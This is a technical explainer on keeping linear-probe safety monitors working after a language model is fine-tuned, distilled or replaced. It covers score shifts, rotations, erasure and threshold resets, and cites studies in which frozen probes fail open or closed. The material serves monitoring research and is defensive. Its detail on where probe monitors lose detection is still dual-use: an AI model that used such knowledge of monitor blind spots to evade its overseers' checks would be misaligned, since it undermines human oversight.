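# Cheap repair of linear probes after a language model is updated

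## What a linear probe reads and how an update makes it stale

A linear probe is a small classifier attached to a language model. It converts numbers that the model computes internally while processing a text into a single score for some property of that text, such as whether a request is harmful or a passage contains personal data. Developers use probes as safety monitors because they add very little computation. Each probe is made for one version of one model, though, and developers keep fine-tuning their models on new data, compressing them to save memory, or replacing them with successors. The old probe still produces scores on the changed model, but those scores may rank texts less accurately, or be so much higher or lower that the old cut-off flags too many or too few texts. Training a new probe from scratch normally solves the problem, although it requires a labelled data set and a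 new round of checks. Several repairs require less work, and which of them can work depends on how the update changed the scores.

### From activations to a flag

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Between layers it carries one vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so at any depth the vector is a running sum of the layers' outputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, the vector has 4,096 numbers. The activation h that a probe reads is this vector at one chosen layer.

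A probe needs one vector, but a prompt has many tokens, so researchers have to choose which tokens to use. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) uses the last token of the prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) averages over the last eight tokens. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) averages over the whole prompt or the whole user message.

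A linear probe's score is w·h + b, a weighted sum of the activation h plus an offset b. The score changes only when the activation moves along the direction w, so an update can change a model's activations a great deal at right angles to w without hurting the probe.

Logistic regression is the usual way to choose w and b. It converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))), and adjusts the weights until labelled harmful prompts get probabilities near 1 and benign prompts get probabilities near 0. Written out, Shire and Kim minimise

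½‖w‖² + C · Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w·h + b))),

where the sum runs over the training prompts and y is +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a benign one. The term ½‖w‖² keeps the weights small, so that a probe with thousands of them does not simply memorise its training set, and C sets the balance between the two terms. They fit each probe on 3,200 prompts and use another 800 to choose C and the layer. Duan makes do with at most 1,000 prompts per task, test prompts included.

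Both Tsatsos and Shire and Kim standardise h before fitting by subtracting each coordinate's mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. One can fold these constants into w and b, so the probe is still linear. But a frozen probe, meaning the old probe applied unchanged to the new model, uses the old model's activation means and standard deviations as well as the old w and b.

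A threshold turns the score into a decision. Shire and Kim set it using only benign prompts held out from training, choosing the lowest threshold that flags at most 1% of them. With 1,000 such prompts, the threshold is close to the tenth-highest score, so it depends on a handful of extreme prompts and is noisy even before any update.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Having a second language model read every conversation could double the running cost, whereas a probe adds little because it reuses activations that the first model already computes. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes were roughly as accurate as a language-model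 monitor, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

The probe they selected learns which tokens to weight within short windows of text, because a plain linear probe averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. Building it also took a lot of other work, much of which would be the same for any probe. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attack prompts, along with benign prompts that resemble attacks. The team trained each design from 100 random starts. It then chose thresholds by minimising a weighted error over several validation sets, with false alarms on ordinary traffic counting ten times as heavily as missed attacks. All of this work was for one model's activations, so a team that faces it again at every release has reason to ask how much of the old probe it can keep. None of this shows whether Google carries old probes over to new versions.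 Shire and Kim, who cite the Gemini deployment, assume in their study that the model is replaced while the probe stays frozen.

### Four ways an update can change the scores

For example, a probe's scores might be normally distributed, with a mean of 0 on benign prompts and 3 on harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 1 on both. A threshold of 2.33 would then flag 1% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones. These two rates are the probe's operating point.

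The probe's AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one, is 0.983. The harmful prompt's score minus the benign prompt's score is normal with mean 3 and spread √2, so it is positive with probability Φ(3/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. In general, when the means lie d spreads apart, AUROC is Φ(d/√2).

If an update shifts the average activation by a vector δ, it shifts the average score by w·δ. A large shift can matter even if it is almost perpendicular to w. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a safety data set for 25 steps and found that the average benign activation had moved by about 51 units, measured in standard deviations of the individual coordinates. The shift was almost perpendicular to w, with a cosine of 0.04, but its component along w was still about two units.

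In the worked example, a shift of +1 raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 9% and the catch rate from 75% to 95%. AUROC does not change, because adding the same number to every score preserves their order. Shire and Kim say a guardrail fails closed when its false-positive rate at least doubles, and fails open when that rate falls by at least half. A shift of −1 makes the probe fail open. It produces almost no false positives, but it catches only 37% of harmful prompts.

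Anyone who watches only AUROC will miss both. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (2023) points out that two sets of outputs can have the same AUROC and need very different thresholds. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, shows this for probes using artificial data. A pure shift left AUROC unchanged to machine precision, while accuracy at the old threshold fell from 0.735 to 0.550, close to chance. This also happens with real updates. In the worst case Shire and Kim measured, false positives rose from 1% to 15% while AUROC moved by less than 0.006. Moving the threshold by the same amount as the scores, or equivalently changing b, repairs the probe.

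An update can also **stretch or shrink** the scores, multiplying the distances between them by the same factor. The ranking again stays the same, so AUROC does not change. If every score in the example grows by half, the false positive rate rises to 6%. If every score halves, the probe flags almost no benign prompts but catches only 5% of harmful ones.

A new threshold repairs either case if the probe makes only a single yes-or-no decision. Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds, in which the probe decides the clear cases and a language model judges those in between. Stretched scores would change how much traffic goes to the language model. Repairing that means resetting the scale as well as the offset, which still requires adjusting only two numbers, b and one multiplier.

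After a **rotation**, the new model still separates harmful from benign prompts as well as the old one did, but along a different direction. Suppose the activations rotate by 60 degrees about the benign mean, in a plane that contains w. If both classes form round clouds, the distance between their means along w shrinks by a factor of cos 60° = 0.5, from 3 to 1.5, while the spread stays at 1. The distribution of benign scores doesn't change, so false positives remain at 1% and a check using only benign prompts would not detect the problem. But AUROC falls to 0.86 and the catch rate to 20%.

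Resetting the threshold on benign prompts changes nothing, because the benign scores have not moved. Lowering it to 0.83 would bring the catch rate back to 75%, with false positives at 20%. A new threshold was similarly limited in Varshney's artificial data, where it recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift but only 17 to 37% of that lost when the signal weakened relative to the noise.

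The 60-degree angle is deliberately severe. Tsatsos measured 17 to 35 degrees between real models and their successors. At 30 degrees, the probe in the example still has an AUROC of 0.967 and catches 61%. Real activations also don't form round clouds, so cos θ is only a reference point.

Repairing a rotation requires a new probe direction. One can get it from labelled examples, either by retraining the probe or by subtracting one class's average activation from the other's. One can also keep the old probe weights w and fit a matrix A that maps the new model's activations h back onto the old model's. This also gives a new direction, because w·(Ah) = (Aᵀw)·h, so applying the old probe to the mapped activations is the same as applying a new probe with weights Aᵀw to the unmapped ones. One can fit A on unlabelled text, whereas the other two methods need labelled examples.

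**Erasure.** The update may leave no direction at that layer that separates the classes as well as before. Suppose the largest separation along any direction in the new activations is 1.5, and w captures all of it. The frozen probe's scores then look exactly as they did after the 60-degree rotation, so the scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A refit probe, trained from scratch on the new model with the full labelled set, can distinguish them because it returns to 0.983 after the rotation but stays at 0.86 after the erasure. No new threshold, map or linear retraining at the same layer can restore the lost separation. The remaining options are another layer, a non-linear probe or a classifier that reads the text.

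| Change to the example | False positives | Harmful caught | AUROC, frozen probe | AUROC, refit probe | What can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.983 | 0.983 | – |
| Shift by +1 | 9% | 95% | 0.983 | 0.983 | New threshold or offset |
| Shift by −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 | 0.983 | New threshold or offset |
| Stretch by 1.5 | 6% | 93% | 0.983 | 0.983 | New threshold, or new scale |
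| Shrink by half | almost 0% | 5% | 0.983 | 0.983 | New threshold, or new scale |
| Rotate by 60° | 1% | 20% | 0.86 | 0.983 | New direction, or a map |
| Erase half the difference | 1% | 20% | 0.86 | 0.86 | Nothing linear at this layer |

Duan's results suggest that erasure is the less common problem. Fine-tuning cut the AUROC of frozen probes by 0.05 or more in 43 to 54% of the cases tested, but in a sample of 42 cases, refitting the probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The two models tested were fairly small, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. These results give reason to expect cheap repairs to work, because the information is usually still there and the old w points slightly the wrong way.

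Real updates mix these changes. For example, a model that rotates its activations about the origin will generally also move the benign mean along w, which adds a shift to the rotation. Varshney recommends running the same inputs through both models and regressing the new scores on the old ones. After a pure shift by 1, all points lie on a line with slope 1 and intercept 1. After a pure shrink by half, they all lie on a line with slope 0.5. The 60-degree rotation also gives slope 0.5 among benign prompts, but the points scatter around the line with a spread of 0.87, because part of each new score comes from a direction that the old probe did not measure. Scatter shows that a new threshold will not be enough, but it does not distinguish rotation from erasure. That still requires refitting the probe, with enough labelled data to rule out a small sample as the reason for a poor refit.

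### Measuring how much a repair wins back

The measure most natural for rankings is the recovery fraction, the share of the lost AUROC that a repair restores:

(repaired AUROC − frozen AUROC) / (old AUROC − frozen AUROC).

A value of 0 means the repair left AUROC unchanged, and 1 means it restored AUROC to its level before the update. Values below 0 occur when a repair lowers AUROC. Values above 1 also occur, since the new model may separate the classes better than the old one did.

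The fraction of lost AUROC that a repair recovers becomes meaningless when little was lost. If AUROC fell from 0.983 to 0.980, a repair with a measured AUROC of 0.985 scores 1.67 and one with 0.975 scores −1.67, yet a test set of ordinary size cannot reliably distinguish the two repairs. The fraction is also undefined for a pure shift, which harms the probe without lowering its AUROC.

Near the top of the AUROC scale, a small drop in AUROC can mean a large drop in the share of harmful prompts a probe catches, which matters when a study defines success. Duan counts a probe as repaired if the repair recovers at least half of the lost AUROC or restores it above 0.70. In the rotation example, recovering half the loss brings AUROC to 0.92. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe then catches 36% of harmful prompts, up from 20% but less than half of the original 75%. The repair therefore recovers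 only about 30% of the lost catch rate, which is the measure someone running a monitor would care about.

The direct measure for a threshold is the realised false-positive rate divided by its target. A value of 1 is on target; the shift of +1 gives about 9. At a 1% target, a test on 1,000 benign prompts should produce about ten false positives, but chance alone moves that count by about three in either direction, so a ratio of 0.7 or 1.3 is not evidence of a fault. To deal with this, Shire and Kim divide their benign prompts 1,000 times into a part that sets the threshold and a part that tests it, and average the results. The ratio needs to be reported with a catch rate because it doesn't measure detection. In the rotation example, the ratio is exactly 1 but the catch rate is 20%.

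A third measure is agreement with the old probe's decisions, which is the share of inputs on which the repaired probe on the new model and the old probe on the old model give the same answer. It suits an operator who has built review queues or user-facing rules around the old probe's behaviour. Two probes can have identical false-positive rates and still flag different people, and only agreement detects this. But raw agreement can be misleadingly high when few inputs are flagged. If 1% of traffic is harmful, the probe in the example flags 1.7% of all inputs, so a broken probe that flags nothing would agree with it 98% of the time. Agreement among the inputs that at least one of the two probes flags is more informative, but it still counts cases where the repaired probe repeats the old probe's mistakes.

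### What a repair consumes

New labels are the most expensive input because people have to read and judge examples. In a field such as cybersecurity, those people need to be experts, because cheaper annotators would get the hard cases wrong.

If the team kept its old labelled prompts, it can run them through the new model, collect fresh activations and reuse the labels with no human work, as long as the labels describe the prompts. A label that describes the old model's response, such as whether the model deceived the user, may be false of the new model's response to the same prompt, so somebody has to label the new responses.

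Resetting a threshold to meet a false-positive target requires only stored benign prompts and the new model to score them. Shire and Kim note that the prompts must be kept, because the old scores alone can't be used to set the new threshold. Kramár and colleagues' method of choosing a threshold also requires labelled attacks, because it uses a weighted error that includes missed attacks.

Fitting a map requires activations from the old and new models on the same inputs. The inputs need no labels, but collecting these pairs normally requires access to the old checkpoint. A developer with the weights on disk has that access, but an outside auditor may not be able to get it once a provider has withdrawn the model. Saving the old activations in advance avoids this problem, and takes little storage if the probe uses an averaged activation at one layer. At two bytes each, 4,096 numbers take about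 8 kilobytes per prompt, or 80 megabytes for ten thousand prompts. Probes that need every token require much more storage. Kramár and colleagues found that training directly on very long prompts, of up to a million tokens, cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, largely because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

Tsatsos counts collecting labelled prompts again as part of the work of retraining a probe for each successor model. This is correct for a team that discarded its prompts or never owned them. A team that still has the prompts, with labels that still apply, can refit the probe by running them through the new model once and fitting another logistic regression. Any repair that takes less work should be judged against this refit.

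## Using the old probe unchanged on distilled and chat successors

Leaving the old probe unchanged takes the least work, and sometimes it is good enough. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which are models trained only to predict text, and ran the frozen probes on two successors of each. One successor is the developer's chat model, made by instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. The other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with its own reasoning model, R1. On all eight successors, the frozen probe ranked prompts about as well as it had on the base model, even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees.

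### How the experiment worked

The training prompts come from XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, it matches a safe question about killing a Python process with an unsafe one about killing a person, so a probe that only learned to spot the word "kill" would do badly. The labels describe what a well-behaved model should refuse, so they still apply after the model changes.

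Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing one or two types of safe prompt and their unsafe counterparts. Tsatsos trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, so it never saw the test group's topic or wording in training. To choose the layer, Tsatsos used the seven training groups, fitting a difference-of-means direction at every layer on six of them and scoring the seventh. Tsatsos repeated this for each of the seven and kept the layer with the best average.

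The base model's probe, including its standardisation constants, was then applied to the successor's activations at the same layer. All models received the prompts as raw text without chat formatting, so that a base model and its successors processed identical tokens.

Tsatsos also trained a new probe, called the refit probe, on each successor with the same prompts at the same layer. Its improvement over the frozen probe is roughly the most that a linear repair could gain there.

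A second test used 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts, all from OR-Bench, a benchmark of excessive refusals. For this test, Tsatsos trained each probe once on all 450 XSTest prompts, at one fixed layer per model family.

### How much was left to repair

On the base models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest and 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench. In the table, "change" is the frozen probe's AUROC on the successor minus its AUROC on the base model. "Refit lead" is the refit probe's AUROC minus the frozen probe's, both on the successor.

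| Successor | Rotation | XSTest change | XSTest refit lead | OR-Bench change | OR-Bench refit lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | 0.006 | −0.010 | 0.009 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | 0.033 | +0.042 | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | 0.020 | +0.011 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | 0.016 | −0.015 | 0.022 |
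| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | −0.006 | 0.027 | +0.016 | −0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | +0.017 | 0.023 | +0.024 | 0.059 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | +0.027 | 0.025 | +0.053 | 0.060 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | +0.006 | 0.010 | +0.011 | 0.020 |

On XSTest, a perfect repair would have gained about 0.02 on average and 0.033 at most. The recovery fraction isn't useful for gains this small, because it would be 200% for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and in five of the eight cases the frozen probe lost nothing on XSTest.

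The largest gaps are on OR-Bench, for the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. These chat models separate the OR-Bench prompts better than their base models do, and the old direction captures only part of the improvement. The frozen probes had not become worse there, so a team that compared them only with their old AUROC would miss a possible gain of 0.06. For the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the refit probe did worse than the frozen one, so refitting does not always give the best result on prompts unlike the training data.

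### Why a large rotation did so little damage

Tsatsos measured rotation as the angle between the base model's difference-of-means direction and its successor's. If that rotation were the only change, the loss at any angle θ would follow from the geometry of the earlier 60-degree example.

Suppose both classes in the successor are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in every direction, and their means are d' standard deviations apart. If the old probe's direction is at an angle θ to the line between the means, the means are d'·cos θ standard deviations apart along that direction, so the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the available separation.

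To test this on data, one inverts the formula AUROC = Φ(d'/√2), which gives d' = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC). The factor √2 cancels in the ratio:

share kept = Φ⁻¹(frozen AUROC) / Φ⁻¹(refit AUROC).

On the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the frozen probe kept about 97% of the separation (Φ⁻¹(0.875) = 1.15 against Φ⁻¹(0.881) = 1.18). Based on the rotation of 34.9 degrees, it should have kept only 82%, and its AUROC should have fallen to 0.83. Averaging over the eight test groups, Tsatsos found that the frozen probe kept 98%, 88%, 92% and 95% of the separation on the four distilled models, compared with the 82 to 86% expected from the angles.

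This is probably because a probe's score doesn't change when activations move perpendicular to its weights w. If fine-tuning adds a perpendicular component to the difference between the class means, the angle between the old and new directions grows, but the average scores of the two classes stay as far apart as before.

This explanation is incomplete. In round clouds, the refit probe could also use the added component, and its separation would grow until the frozen probe's separation was again cos θ times the refit probe's. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that would put the refit probe's AUROC at about 0.92, but it reached only 0.881, so the refit probe gained little from the added component. Perhaps the activations vary a lot along that component for reasons unrelated to harm, or a few hundred prompts are too few for the probe to learn to use it.

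The evidence for the pattern is weak, and Tsatsos calls the finding exploratory. Treating the four distilled models as four observations gives p = 0.035, and the shares for the chat models were sometimes above cos θ and sometimes below it.

There is clearer evidence that the angle is a poor sign of whether the old probe still works. In the four distilled models, the harm direction rotated by 30 degrees or more, but XSTest AUROC changed by about 0.01 or less. Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to harm by similar amounts. Tsatsos tested 38 of these, built from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How". The angle also depends on how the coordinates are scaled. Without rescaling, the cosine for Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across test groups, because a few coordinates with very large values dominate it.

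### How far the result reaches

The experiment cannot rule out modest losses. Any two of the eight training sets share six of their seven groups, so their results are correlated and the usual confidence intervals are too narrow. Even these intervals include a loss of up to 0.045 for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When Tsatsos fixed the layer, the AUROC on the distilled Llama model fell by only 0.019 on average, but by 0.125 on prompts about historical events. That group contains just 50 prompts, so part of the larger fall may be due to chance.

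All four families descend from Qwen2.5 or Llama-3.1, and all four distilled models were made with the same recipe. Tsatsos also tried checkpoints trained by reinforcement learning alone, but their activations were almost identical to the base models' (cosines of at least 0.9998), so they were not a useful test of whether a probe survives change. Heavier or more targeted updates can do more harm to probes. Duan reports that training aimed at privacy did the most damage to privacy probes.

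Good ranking did not guarantee a good threshold. At the default threshold, where the probe's estimated probability of harm is one half, the base probes flagged 29 to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38 to 68% on the distilled models, although AUROC barely changed in three of the four families. Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets without any model update. On the base models, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. A team that changes its model and its traffic at the same time therefore can't attribute every change in the flag rate to the model.

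### The position of the activation matters

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a case where old directions transferred much less well. The study covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, which developers had turned into assistants. In the main task, the models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The prompt presents the text, asks the question and ends where the model would begin its answer.

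At every layer, Laubrock trained a probe on each version, tested it on the other, and measured how much d' it lost relative to a probe trained and tested on the same version. For activations averaged over the text itself, the mean loss was at most 0.15 at every layer. Many of these probes had the maximum measurable score, which can hide small losses. On short chat messages, where scores were below the maximum, the largest loss was still only 0.16.

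At the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average loss in d' across the upper third of the layers was 0.7 to 1.9. A loss of 1 lowers the AUROC of a probe that starts at d' = 2 from 0.92 to 0.76. Probes trained on the post-trained model itself still worked at this position, so most of the loss came from a change in direction. But in four of the six families, these probes were weaker than the base model's on at least one set of texts, which suggests that post-training also erased some of the information.

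Laubrock standardised each version's activations with that version's own means and standard deviations. This is already a small repair to the transferred probes, and it needs unlabelled activations from the new model. Rescaling each coordinate did not fix the remaining loss.

Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of a raw prompt, all part of the request itself. In a deployed chat model, formatting tokens follow the request and mark where the answer begins. A probe that reads those tokens is closer to Laubrock's last-position case, so Tsatsos's result is little evidence that it would work unchanged on a successor.

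### When the model has changed its mind

A frozen probe can also score differently because the property it measures has changed. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fitted truth probes on 1,600 true and false statements, froze them, and then fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents about a fictitious AI system with a quirk, such as promoting itself. These updates start from finished chat models, so they test continued fine-tuning rather than the step from base to chat.

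On simple true and false statements in raw form, the frozen probe's AUROC on Qwen3-14B fell from 1.000 to between 0.968 and 0.985, depending on the quirk. When the statements were in the format used to serve the model, without a system prompt, AUROC fell from 0.978 to an average of 0.899. On the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it stayed at 1.000, but only on the easy raw statements and with one quirk.

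In a harder test, the probe had to separate statements that real things exist from statements that fictional or made-up things exist. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B. When Nutter and colleagues trained the same update on Qwen's base model and added the resulting weight change to the chat model, the AUROC fell only to 0.75.

The fall to 0.65 is not enough to show that the probe had gone stale, because it may have been correctly reading a changed belief. The fine-tuned Qwen model's own answers had also become much worse at separating real from made-up things. The gap between the probability of "real" it gave to real things and to made-up ones shrank from 87 to 31 percentage points. If so, a repair that forced the probe back to 0.84 would hide the change it was built to detect.

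*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) shows how to tell whether a probe's scores fell because the model changed or because the probe went stale. The researchers fine-tuned a model into 30 personas and trained a new truth probe on each. They then scored 14,400 statements with the old and new probes on both the original and the persona models. The average score was lower on the persona models than on the original, by 0.35 with the old probe and by 0.29 with the new ones. Because the drops were similar, most of the fall came from changes in the models rather than from staleness.

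The weights of the old and new probes were also almost parallel, with a cosine of about 0.97. But on the same model, the new probes scored statements about 0.4 lower on average than the old ones, a larger shift than the fine-tuning caused. A refit can therefore need a new threshold even when it barely changes the probe's direction.

### Probes built to survive an update

One can also prepare for updates when first training the probe. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) replace each activation with its angles to the activations of a fixed set of reference prompts (anchors) and train the probe on those angles. Their main version joins the activations of several layers before computing the angles.

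Two Qwen2.5 models were fine-tuned on refusal data, following Duan's set-up. Ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 AUROC points on the 3-billion-parameter model and 5 to 8 on the 7-billion one, where a point is 0.01. Anchored probes lost about 3 to 4 points on the smaller model and about 1 point or less on the larger. Anchored probes that read a single layer did much worse, and on the larger model they often lost more than ordinary probes, so the angles alone do not explain the benefit. Keeping the old anchor activations was usually as good as or better than recomputing them with the updated model.

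### What to measure before paying for a repair

The first step is to test the frozen probe on labelled prompts outside its training set. Both the AUROC and the error rates at the old threshold matter, because Tsatsos's probes kept their AUROC while flagging more benign prompts. The test prompts should have the chat formatting used in deployment, and the probe should read the same token positions as in deployment. Given the results for the historical-events group, it is also worth checking each category of prompt separately.

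The second is the refit probe's lead over the frozen probe on the same prompts. A lead near zero means that a new direction would gain little, even if the frozen probe ranks prompts badly. Small leads are hard to measure because, with 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, an AUROC near 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.015. Testing both probes on the same prompts cancels some of this noise, but a lead of 0.01 would still be a weak reason to spend money.

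A classifier trained only on the words of the prompts is also a useful baseline. Tsatsos's best one reached 0.728 on XSTest, far below the probes, but 0.640 on OR-Bench, close to the Llama probe's 0.669. A probe with so small an advantage may not be worth repairing, since a word-based classifier doesn't use the model's activations, so changes to them don't affect it.

Indirect signs are poor substitutes for these tests. Shire and Kim predicted that moving from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B would keep the false-positive rate within about one to three times its target, but the rate fell outside that range. They also expected frozen probes to lose more AUROC with longer fine-tuning, but their results did not support this. A team without labelled attacks can at least run stored benign prompts through the new model and count how many the old threshold flags.

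## Resetting the threshold and score scale

If that count is far from its target, the easiest repair is to keep the probe's direction and change only how its scores become decisions. The team can choose a new threshold, add an offset to every score, rescale the scores, or update the constants that standardise the activations. Most of these repairs need no new labels. When Shire and Kim reset thresholds on benign prompts, the average false-positive rate returned to within 4% of its target in all nine cases they tried. But these repairs leave the order of the scores unchanged or nearly unchanged, so they can't fix a probe that now ranks prompts badly.

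### Why rescaling cannot change AUROC

Suppose a repair replaces every score s with a·s + c, where a is positive. If a harmful prompt has score s₁ and a benign prompt has score s₀, then a·s₁ + c > a·s₀ + c exactly when s₁ > s₀, so every pair keeps its order and AUROC does not change. The same is true of any strictly increasing function of s. A negative a would reverse every pair and turn an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

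With a single threshold T, changing the scale a or offset c of the score s is equivalent to changing the threshold, since a·s + c ≥ T means s ≥ (T − c)/a. Resetting the scale separately matters only when a system has several thresholds or shows reviewers a probability.

Restandardising the input features is a partial exception. A frozen probe still uses the old model's mean m and standard deviation σ for each coordinate. Replacing m with the new model's mean m′ adds the constant w·(m − m′)/σ to every score, which only changes the offset. Replacing σ with the new model's σ′ changes the effective weight on each raw coordinate from w/σ to w/σ′. If some coordinates' standard deviations grew more than others', the probe's direction turns slightly and AUROC can change.

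### What real updates did to the scores

Shire and Kim studied 16 public model updates, two of them with a second set of prompts, which gives 18 test cells. In each cell they set the threshold for 1% false positives on the old model, then applied the same probe and threshold to the new one. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any cell.

The nine cells of the first phase start from base models that read raw text. In eight of them the update produced a chat model, and in the ninth it replaced Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. The second phase covers nine updates, mostly between versions of chat models, and uses the developers' chat formatting.

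The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine first-phase cells and two of the nine second-phase cells. The probes also caught more harmful prompts in all ten of these cells. The worst case mentioned earlier, a rise in the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when Mistral-7B became a chat model. One second-phase update, from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral's chat model, instead cut the share of harmful prompts caught from 0.738 to 0.365, with almost no false positives. Because the phases differ in both the kind of update and the input format, their counts don't show which kind of update is more dangerous.

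These counts are descriptive. For other results, Shire and Kim registered predictions by committing them to their own code repository, usually before running the test. But they chose the definition of damage after seeing the first scores, and they had no written rule for choosing which updates went into the first phase.

They did register a test of what was happening to the scores. Their two-moment model uses the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores, μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. It moves every old score s to

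μ₁ + (s − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold. The distribution keeps its shape, including any long upper tail, while its position and width change.

Small changes in the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores can together raise the false-positive rate more than either does alone. In the earlier example, moving the mean from 0 to 0.5 raises the rate from 1% to 3.4%, and increasing the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2 raises it to 2.6%. Doing both raises it to 6.4%.

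Shire and Kim predicted that the model would come within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in the false-positive rate in at least 80% of 63 second-phase combinations of update and layer. It did so in 90%, and a version that allowed only a shift did so in 73%. The test was made easier by the 41 combinations in which the rate changed by no more than a factor of 1.5. In the other 22, the model was close in 17 and the shift-only version in 9.

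The model describes the change only after the fact, because its new mean and standard deviation come from the same benign prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces. It also leaves out harmful prompts. Still, its accuracy suggests that most of the damage to the false-positive rate came from a shift and stretch in the benign scores, which a new threshold can repair.

A team can check whether a probe needs repair by estimating the new false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of its stored benign scores, assuming a normal distribution. Across 156 first-phase combinations of cell and layer, this estimate flagged 92% of the damaged ones and cleared 90% of the others. Counting the stored prompts that score above the old threshold worked about as well, flagging 94% and clearing 89%, and requires no assumption about the distribution. A check based on AUROC flagged only 2% of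 the damaged combinations.

### A new threshold from benign prompts

To reset a 1% threshold, a team runs 1,000 stored benign prompts through the new model, scores them with the old probe and takes the tenth-highest score as the new threshold. This takes one pass through the model and a sort. Shire and Kim report that, for the nine first-phase cells, the new false-positive rate averaged 0.98 to 1.02 times its target with stored prompts and 0.96 to 1.02 times with fresh benign prompts from the same source.

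The reset also worked when a small neural network replaced the linear probe. In all nine cells, it brought the false-positive rate to between half and twice the target, as Shire and Kim had predicted in a registered entry. The results for the linear probe are descriptive.

When the threshold is reset to give a 1% false-positive rate, the share of harmful prompts caught depends on the new model. With stored prompts, this share ranged from 0.351 to 0.721 across the nine cells. It was close to or above the old model's share in seven cells, but lower in the two that used the Mistral update. In those two, it fell from 0.396 to 0.351 on one set of prompts and from 0.713 to 0.626 on the other, though these drops barely showed in AUROC.

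The drop can look much worse to an operator who compares the probe just before and after the reset. After the Mistral update, the probe with its old threshold caught 79.1% of the harmful prompts and flagged 15% of the benign ones. Resetting the threshold cut the catch rate by more than half. A team that can review more flagged prompts might prefer a new false-positive target between the reset probe's rate and 15%.

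The reported resets do not include the update that cut detection to 0.365. The probe's AUROC was still 0.973 after that update, so a lower threshold would probably recover much of the lost detection.

In a harder test, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*) fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples, which almost eliminated refusals, and applied frozen probes that read the last token of the prompt. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, but their accuracy at the old threshold was 0.60 or less, compared with 0.50 for guessing, in 49 of 72 combinations of model, layer and training run.

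Lee and colleagues used separate prompts for training, calibration and testing on Llama-3.1-8B, and chose a new threshold that would flag 5% of 100 benign prompts. This raised balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of benign prompts let through) from 0.602 to 0.713 on average. The false-positive rate was 4 to 9%, so a balanced accuracy of 0.713 means the repaired probe caught only about half of the harmful prompts. At the shallowest of the four layers, the data were consistent with no gain.

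On a model fine-tuned on benign data, the same procedure lowered balanced accuracy at all four layers, by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points. This may be partly because the old threshold was a probability of one half, which treats both kinds of error alike, while the new one aimed for 5% false positives. It therefore makes sense to check a reset against the error rates a team wants, and to keep the old threshold if it still meets them.

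### The prompts must match the traffic

*The Base Case* (2026), an anonymous study summarised by Shire and Kim, tested probes on successive checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with a target false-positive rate of 5%. The rankings remained reliable, but the thresholds drifted. Resetting a threshold on benign inputs restored its false-positive rate only when those inputs came from the population used to validate the original threshold.

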